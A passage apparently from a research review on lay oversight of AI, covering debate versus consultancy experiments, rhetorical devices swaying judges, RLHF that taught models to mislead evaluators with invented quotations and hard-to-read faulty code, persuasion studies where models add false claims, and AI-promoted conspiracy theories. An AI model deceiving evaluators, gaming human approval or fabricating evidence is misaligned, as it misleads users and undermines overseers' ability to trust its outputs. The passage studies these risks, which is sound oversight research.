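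The comparison between the formats has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group, and each had already done several sessions. They do not seem to have known more, since their initial accuracy was only about two points higher, but they may have been harder to mislead, which could account for some of the drop in corruptions. The gain from before to after each debate does not depend on this comparison, but it was also measured in people chosen for diligence who had some practice at questioning an AI.

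The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by four to ten percentage points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead was ten points on COVID-19, so it was presumably about four on climate.

### Science that few people follow

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people closer to ordinary laypeople in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific. Each judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice, and the instructions forbade looking anything up.

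The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that the public hears little about, such as mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and the imaging of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between a pair of more specific statements, each matching one of the general ones. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

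Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. In this debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest side answered that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A reader who has heard of Concorde can settle the matter at once, but other readers have to decide which of two confident arguments is made up.

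| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 23 changed their answer, and 19 of those changes were corrections. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 34 changed their answer, 16 for the better and 18 for the worse.

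Reading a debate more than doubled the accuracy of people who started with a false general belief, but only to 44%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Whether debate beat consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. This holds for the change within each group, but it does not establish that debate readers ended up more accurate than people who had a consultant. The final scores were 53 right out of 92 (58%) for debate and 39 right out of 80 (49%) for consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time.

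Debate looks better when the groups are compared on their change in accuracy, where it leads by 19 points (p = 0.03 in a rough test, before any correction for multiple tests). But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Most of that gap comes from people with false general beliefs, who started at 20.0% in the debate group and 37.5% in the other. Nobody had read any arguments at that stage, so the gap was presumably due to chance in who ended up in which group.

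Two further groups in the same study, of 127 and 105 people, read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant alone, and both were smaller than the main group's 16-point gain. Across all 324 debate readers, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so 10 points is a more believable estimate than 16 of how much reading a debate improves these people's accuracy. The pooled group also started at nearly the same accuracy as the consultancy group, but the difference in final accuracy is still not significant (p is about 0.1).

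The difference between the formats becomes much clearer when people who started wrong and people who started right are counted separately.

| Study and format | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (all 324 readers) | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

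In both studies, people who started with a wrong answer were about as likely to correct it after a consultancy as after a debate. People who started with the right answer were much more likely to be misled by a consultant than by a debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, 44% were misled by a consultant and 16% by a debate, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Their consultant moved people away from the truth as easily as towards it, whereas debate readers were at least twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

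So in these experiments, debate mainly protected people who were already right. That is valuable when an AI might be arguing for something false, but it is a smaller benefit than the titles of the two papers suggest. The formats also differed in more than the presence of an opponent, because Carro's participants could question the consultant but only read the debate. However, Khan and colleagues found that questions made no difference to how well people judged debates.

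### When most people are right already

Carro and colleagues wanted about half their participants to start with a false general belief, and where the split was uneven, they deleted surplus responses at random. The starting accuracies therefore don't measure how often the public is wrong, and the net gain from debate depends on the share of participants who started with a false belief.

The break-even formula for overruling a model also applies here, with people's first answers in place of the model's. At the pooled rates of 35% corrected and 16% corrupted, reading debates raises average accuracy only if fewer than about 69% of people start out right. At Rahman and colleagues' rates, the limit is about 75%. If 80% of the public would get a question right, debates like these could make people slightly less accurate on average. This assumes that the rates stay the same on easier questions, which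 is doubtful, since people are probably surer of their answers there and the false side has a weaker case.

Final accuracy was also low. The main debate group scored 57.6%, with a margin of error from about 47% to 68%, which includes chance (50%). The pooled result is clearly better than chance, but not by much. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the one used in the debates, it picked the right statement about 85% of the time. Where such an honest answer is available, these participants would have been right far more often if they had accepted it.

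Flaws in the answer key may explain some of the shortfall. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA's website, and no subject experts checked them. One of the general statements labelled true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a well-informed participant could reasonably dispute. Flaws like this would lower the scores for both formats.

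### Two kinds of wrong belief

The two studies tested different kinds of people and beliefs. Rahman's judges had lived through the pandemic and held firm views about it, but those views had little bearing on many of the individual claims. In Carro's study, the general belief bore directly on the specific question, but most people probably did not hold it very firmly. Someone who says that exascale computers don't exist yet, for example, may be guessing. Participants' average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, and a third of their specific answers did not fit the general belief they had just chosen.

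Neither experiment therefore provides much evidence about laypeople who are convinced of a particular falsehood. The closest evidence is the one-in-three correction rate among Rahman's judges who were confidently wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people with lower initial confidence gained about four points more from debate than the others, which hints at the same pattern, but the difference was not significant.

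Carro's 58% is the more relevant figure for judging what untrained people can do. It comes from members of the public who each read a few hundred words on a subject they knew little about. Rahman's 70% comes from people the researchers had selected twice, who could question both debaters, and who were already right 63% of the time. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the people and how much to the questions, because no group judged both sets of questions.

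### Applying a debate to another question

A debate would be more useful if its effect carried over to related questions. To test whether it does, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. After the debate about the American ban, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

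Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the different question asked afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main debate group. But the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the benefit could be much weaker on related questions. The 58.4% was also not significantly better than chance.

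Even a solid result would be less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had told the debaters to argue consistently from the general true or false statement. A debate about the ban was therefore also a debate about whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, and anyone it convinced that Concorde was real already knew most of what they needed to answer the question about the accident. People with false general beliefs seem to have benefited from this, rising from 31.3% to 47.9%, while those with true ones slipped from 73.2% to 70.7%.

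### Keeping only the confident verdicts

An overseer could use only the verdicts that people give with high confidence. Among people who had read a debate, Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of all verdicts were right, and 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. The verdicts below that threshold must have been right about 56% of the time.

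Confidence is therefore only a weak sign that a verdict is right. Khan and colleagues' trained judges, who could rely on genuine quotations, were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% sure. If someone accepted only the most confident verdicts from Carro's participants, a quarter of those verdicts would still be wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the questions would have to go to somebody else.

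How well a filter like this works also depends on how people became confident. In Carro's consultancy group, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The debate group's confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. The researchers tested the filter only on people who had read debates, and it would probably work much worse on people who had heard from a single adviser. Reported confidence also shouldn't be read as a probability, since Rahman's judges were overconfident after both formats, most of all when they rated their confidence above 80.

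### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They took people who had separately read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and counted each group's majority verdict. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

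These are the highest final accuracies for people in the study, but voting accounts for only a small part of them. The readers who made up the groups were already right 58.6% of the time after the debate, so combining three verdicts added roughly four percentage points, or seven with weighting. Weighted voting was right in two more groups out of 72 than simple voting. Simple voting was also far more accurate in groups where most members had started with a true general belief (83.3%) than in groups where most had started with a false one (41.7%), since a majority vote tends to strengthen whatever most members already lean towards.

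Discussing the debate with others did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate and giving a second verdict, 127 people joined online chats of two to four participants for three to ten minutes, with a researcher present to keep the conversation balanced. Six people then changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

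Another 105 people each had a discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, without being told whether their partners were people or machines. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance, and their confidence also rose by five points. Everyone had already read three rounds of argument from both sides, so they probably learned little new from the discussion.

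## How do persuasive models change lay judgment?

More persuasive models can make lay judgment more or less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. People also respond to things other than evidence. In Park and colleagues' study, confident wording led readers to flag fewer errors. A model can exploit this on purpose in a debate or learn to exploit it from human ratings. It can also make more claims in a conversation than anyone can check.

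### Rhetoric in a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) turned four detective stories into debates between two AIs. One AI accused the real culprit, while the other accused an innocent character, the one readers of the original story had suspected most. Each AI described the case, made its accusation and then replied to the other. The 369 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged one debate without having read the story and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the real culprit.

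In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device. Half the time this was the side telling the truth.

| Device | What the AI did | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts it had picked for its opening | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty pattern of argument, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical-sounding terms | 7.2 points |
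| Length | Used more words and an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |

Taken together, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single device had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged debates with each one, so the experiment can't show which device works best.

The 8.6-point estimate is half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker used a device (67%) and when the second speaker did (50%). In the debates without devices, 71% chose the first speaker, but only 72 people judged those debates, so that figure could be off by about ten points either way. It is therefore weak evidence that the devices helped only second speakers.

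The effect may be larger than it would be in a real debate. Before people saw each manipulated debate, six language models judged it, and the researchers rewrote it until at least one model moved towards the side using the rhetorical device and none moved away. People therefore saw only rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge. A model trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked, so these debates fairly represent a skilled manipulator's rhetoric, but not rhetoric in general.

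The opponent also had no chance to object, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches. The other side's speeches still responded to the original versions, so nobody pointed out a fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate depends on an opponent who does this. Its absence limits how far the debates support Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' conclusion that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side can respond.

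A more basic problem for debate is that the judges did hardly better than chance. The published figures imply that about 51% named the culprit, whether or not a debater used a device. The devices could not lower average accuracy, because they helped the true side as often as the false one. Debates without devices did not help the judges find the culprit, probably because the innocent suspect looked so guilty. Judges with so little to guide them may be unusually easy to sway by style.

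### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. They reported some bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones. Only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a device, and 11% identified the device. Length was the easiest device to identify, but only about one person in five got it right.

The 88 people who identified the manipulating side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have made them more sceptical. But they answered the question about manipulation after reaching a verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

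Either way, they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). The manipulating side was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting it led people away from the right answer as often as towards it. A judge who spots a fallacy still needs evidence about whether the conclusion is true.

Experience did not protect people either. Those who said they were familiar with a device followed it just as often as those who were not, and experience judging debates did not improve accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Khan and colleagues' trained judges could use confidence to pick out reliable verdicts, but here selecting verdicts by confidence would have yielded slightly worse ones.

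### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but their design cannot separate order from story difficulty. Each story had a fixed order, and the true side appears to have gone first in the two stories that judges found easiest, where accuracy was 72% and 66%, compared with 51% and 29% in the others.

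Across all four stories, about 61% of judges chose the first speaker. This could be an order effect, but with so few stories, the first speaker may have accused the more suspicious character more often. Having half the judges of each story read the debate in the opposite order would show which explanation is right.

Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference comes from a single story about a stolen diamond necklace. Heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, while an innocent colonel had coat pockets big enough to hide a necklace. In that story, 29 of the 34 participants who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. In the story about a missing quarterback, participants who cited physical evidence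 were right less often than the others (63% against 76%), and almost no one cited any in the two hardest stories.

The finding fits the explanation that judges do well when a debate contains a decisive clue and they attend to it. It does not support the more general rule that judges should look for physical evidence. Even these judges sided with whoever was using a device 69% of the time, about as often as everyone else.

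### Training on human approval

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues told their models which devices to use. A model might also learn to use such devices during training if they lead to better ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens.

They began by distinguishing three measures of quality in RLHF: correctness, human approval and an automatic score. Developers want correct answers, but human approval is only a rough guide to correctness because evaluators are busy and miss errors. People are also too slow to rate every output during training, so an automatic score usually stands in for their approval. Training directly raises only this score. If the score misses the same errors people do, training can also raise human approval without making the answers any better.

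The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people evaluate the answers before and after training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two automatic scores for this task, one built from judgments collected by Khan and colleagues and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the second task, the model wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program. This reward imitated how evaluators had checked programs in a trial, which was mostly with a few simple tests.

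These evaluators were not laypeople. The 35 who judged story answers were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the story but had only three minutes per question. The ten who judged programs were engineering or computer-science students experienced in the programming language, and they had ten minutes per program.

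| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, score from earlier judges | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, score from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' detection rate fell from 53–70% before training to 30–52% after it. In the first row, 58.5% of their final verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain the drop, because they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

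### What the trained models did

On the story questions, the untrained model's errors were often easy to spot. Its arguments might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, or include invented evidence unrelated to the question. The trained model's arguments supported one answer consistently, contained subtler errors about cause and effect, and quoted passages selectively.

The trained model also invented more convincing evidence. One question was about the effect of moving money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more funds. The untrained model supported it with a loose economic argument, while the trained model made up quotations with precise figures for the benefits to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator who accepted this answer explained that the "statement and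 statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluator could have searched the text for the quotations, as Bowman and colleagues' participants learned to do, but the invented figures seem to have made checking feel unnecessary.

The trained model's faulty programs avoided the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the program passed. In one pair of faulty programs, only the trained model's version got through the evaluators' checks, even though it passed just 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's version passed 58%.

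### Whether ordinary training does this

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended product of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reran part of the experiment with the original code and found that the software had cut off the stories after a few hundred words. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The automatic score also didn't take the story into account, so the model couldn't learn which answers were right. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for whichever answer had that letter.

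Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model that could process whole stories, had it reason before answering, and also gave the scoring model the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the two versions of the story task and did not have people evaluate the results.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the scoring model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. They still describe the result as unintended.

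The critics have the better case about ordinary RLHF, because no developer would deliberately train a model on questions it cannot answer, and accuracy rose once the model had the information it needed to answer correctly. But the original human results still hold. Experienced readers with the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. The experiment is best understood as a test of what happens when the training score rewards plausibility regardless of truth. Lay raters' scores come close to this when the answers are about surgery or tax law, although the raters would still catch some errors.

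The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problems were cut off, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that the general danger is real, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a newer study, reports that rewarding a model only for how far it shifted beliefs, regardless of honesty, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including made-up claims. The model became both better behaved and more persuasive when the researchers gave it explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that took honesty into account. Training a model to persuade therefore need not make it deceptive, but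 avoiding deception requires a reward that accounts for honesty.

### Persuasion by volume

In everyday use, a person usually talks to one model, with no opponent arguing the other side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion in this setting, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to change their view, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

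The researchers randomly assigned the models persuasion strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

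The models' claims were at least mostly accurate 81% of the time, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. Using a scoring model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

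The researchers also estimated how a model that combined all the most persuasive choices would behave. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average model made 5.6, with 16.0% inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce a lot of evidence runs short of good evidence and adds false claims. The trade-off also had an exception, because training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by about five points and left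 their persuasiveness unchanged.

### Too much to check

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested the importance of volume more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They still moved people's views 4.6 points less than the AI did, and ordinary members of the public moved them 8.2 points less than the AI.

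The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. People talking to it also found it less informative, but its perceived warmth fell much less.

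The most worrying result for oversight is that people reacted to inaccurate claims much as they did to accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate and accurate claims were equally linked to people feeling they had learned a lot, and were about equally persuasive.

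Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again. This decline matters for elections but offers little reassurance about oversight, because a rater or judge gives a verdict right after reading the argument.

### Changed opinions and wrong answers

A change of opinion is not necessarily a mistake. Someone whose support for a tax on flights rises from 40 to 50 after a conversation about emissions may have learned several relevant facts and been right to reconsider. The studies of political persuasion show that AI can change people's opinions and that people don't notice false claims, but they cannot show how often anyone reached a wrong conclusion, because political questions like this one have no agreed right answer.

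Measuring how persuasive models change lay judgment requires questions with known answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people from Prolific a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Most had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for being persuasive. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

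| Chat partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15 when it was deceptive. On average, a deceptive AI lowered accuracy about twice as much as a deceptive human did.

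Whether talking to such an adviser is worthwhile depends on how often it argues for the right answer. Quiz takers resisted 55.1% of Claude's wrong answers and rejected 17.6% of its right ones. By the break-even formula, using their own judgment beats accepting everything Claude says only if Claude argues for the right answer less than about 76% of the time. Talking to Claude beats ignoring it if Claude argues for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. Listening and then deciding is therefore better than both accepting every answer and ignoring Claude only between those limits.

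This assumes that people respond the same way however often the adviser lies, but they became somewhat warier during the quiz. The share who followed Claude towards a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while the share who followed it towards a right answer did not clearly fall. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it were also less willing to follow Claude later. Jones and colleagues' participants learned much less about a bad adviser when nobody told them the correct answers. Learning may have been easier in the quiz because people already knew some of the answers and could tell when Claude was arguing for a wrong one, which an overseer who knows nothing about the subject could not do.

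The DeepSeek v3 model produced similar results in a follow-up that included questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with truthful help and 57.8% with deceptive help.

### Correcting false beliefs

Persuasive AI can also leave people with more accurate beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that people who believed a conspiracy theory became less convinced of it after a model argued against it. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes these effects as unusually large, at roughly one standard deviation. Its own analysis of such conversations links larger changes in belief to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

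The facts seem to matter more than who presents them. In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, talking to a model reduced these beliefs about equally whether the researchers described it as an AI tool or as a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, that chatbots have this effect even though people perceive them as AI.

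So people do respond to evidence, even on subjects where they have a reputation for stubbornness. But when a model corrects a false belief by giving accurate information to someone who trusts it, that doesn't show the person could have recognised inaccurate information. To test this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the model argue both for and against conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

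Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model argued either for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
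| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the model raised some people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it lowered others'. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. However, large shifts were more often towards the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

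Participants also preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they already found somewhat believable, so the honest model had to contradict them. But if a developer trained a model on ratings like these, the training would favour the misleading version. This is the danger Wen and colleagues had in mind, though here it comes from real people's ratings rather than a faulty automatic score.

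### Misleading people with true claims

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Both safeguards changed the model's behavior without making the participants any better at resisting false arguments.

The instruction also did not remove the effect entirely. Belief still rose by 4.6 points, although only 5.9% of the model's claims were clearly false. Some of the rise may come from those few claims, but a model can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Someone who looked up each statement separately would find almost nothing wrong, because the fault would lie in what the model left out. Omissions were also the kind of error that Park and colleagues' readers were least likely to notice.

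Hearing the opposing case can correct false beliefs. After the conversations promoting a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. So the false beliefs were not hard to undo, at least straight away. But the experimenters had told participants which side was lying. An opponent in a real debate would not have that advantage, because the dishonest side would make the same accusation.

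A warning that lowers trust in all of an AI's answers doesn't help people tell which ones deserve it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations reduced these misconceptions on average, but by 28% less when a short message had told people that the model was biased against their party. The message made people more resistant to a model that was right, though the same distrust might protect them from one that was wrong.

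## Can a crowd of laypeople check facts as well as professionals?

A single layperson's verdict is often wrong, but several people's verdicts can be more reliable together if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question without influencing each other, and each has the same chance *p* of being right. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are, so its accuracy is

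*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each person is right 58% of the time, a majority of three is right about 62% of the time (0.195 + 0.424), which is close to what Carro and colleagues' debate readers achieved when the researchers counted their votes in threes. If each person is right 41% of the time, the majority is right only 37% of the time. Larger groups raise the first figure and lower the second.

| Accuracy of each person | 3 people | 25 people | 101 people |
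|---|---|---|---|
| 58% on every question | 62% | 79% | 95% |
| 41% on every question | 37% | 18% | 3% |
| 75% on half the questions, 41% on the other half | 61% | 59% | 52% |

The people in the last row are also right 58% of the time on average, but they share many of their mistakes. On half the questions, something such as a common misconception or a convincing fake source misleads most of them. A crowd of 101 gets nearly all of those questions wrong and nearly all of the others right, so it is less accurate than a typical member. People's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict a crowd's accuracy.

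The same is true when people give ratings on a scale and researchers average them. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, describe each rating as a sum:

judgment = truth + group offset + individual noise

The noise comes from tiredness, distraction and personal quirks. It differs from person to person, so it shrinks as more people rate the same item. The group offset is the error that the whole group shares, from lack of expertise or political bias, and adding more people doesn't reduce it.

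### Panels that read only the headline

News stories are a good test of lay crowds because professionals already check them. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged as worth checking. In early 2020, 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small tasks rated 20 articles each. They had no training and spent about 36 seconds per article. All of them saw the headline and opening lines, and half also saw the publisher's web address. Three professional fact-checkers independently researched every article.

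The three professionals often disagreed. When they classified articles as true, misleading, false or impossible to tell, all three chose the same category for only 49% of them. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62.

Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of small lay panels, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. With eight people who had seen the publisher, the panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which is not significantly below 0.62. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66. Given a random true article and a random one that was not true, a panel of 26 would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. The panels did best on articles about which the professionals were unanimous. Individual participants still made many mistakes, so the panels' accuracy depended on averaging.

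However, the comparison favoured the crowd. Allen and colleagues scored each panel against the average of three professionals, but scored each professional against just one other. An average is easier to agree with because it contains less noise. Resnick and colleagues point out that when an appendix to the study scores both against a single professional, the crowd does slightly worse than a professional would. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.66 with the average of three professionals corresponds to about 0.57 with one of them.

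### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected popular articles from low-quality news sites within a day of publication and sent each one to professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults recruited through a survey firm. Everyone had to respond within 72 hours of the article's publication, often before any fact-checking organisation had looked at it.

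*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) summarises results from 135 articles and 12,883 lay ratings. The researchers treated the professionals' most common verdict as the right answer. Lay crowds matched it less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched the other professionals' verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same articles.

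These numbers are also uncertain. A score of 65% on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so Resnick and colleagues think chance could explain the gap between crowd and professional. The scoring was uneven here too, because Godel and colleagues compared the crowd with the full panel of professionals but had to compare each professional with only the rest of the panel. This could have raised or lowered the professional's score.

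The choice of articles may matter more. Many of Allen's articles were months or years old, and some came from mainstream publishers, while Godel's were new and came from sites known for publishing false stories. Judging a story is much easier for a crowd that has had months to hear that it is false than for one that sees it on the day it appears.

### Asking the panel to do some research

Resnick and colleagues had people rate 368 articles from both collections and varied how much work the raters had to do. Some people only opened the article and rated how misleading it was. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed up to four of those links, including the ones most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each article received 54 ratings in each condition, 18 from each political group.

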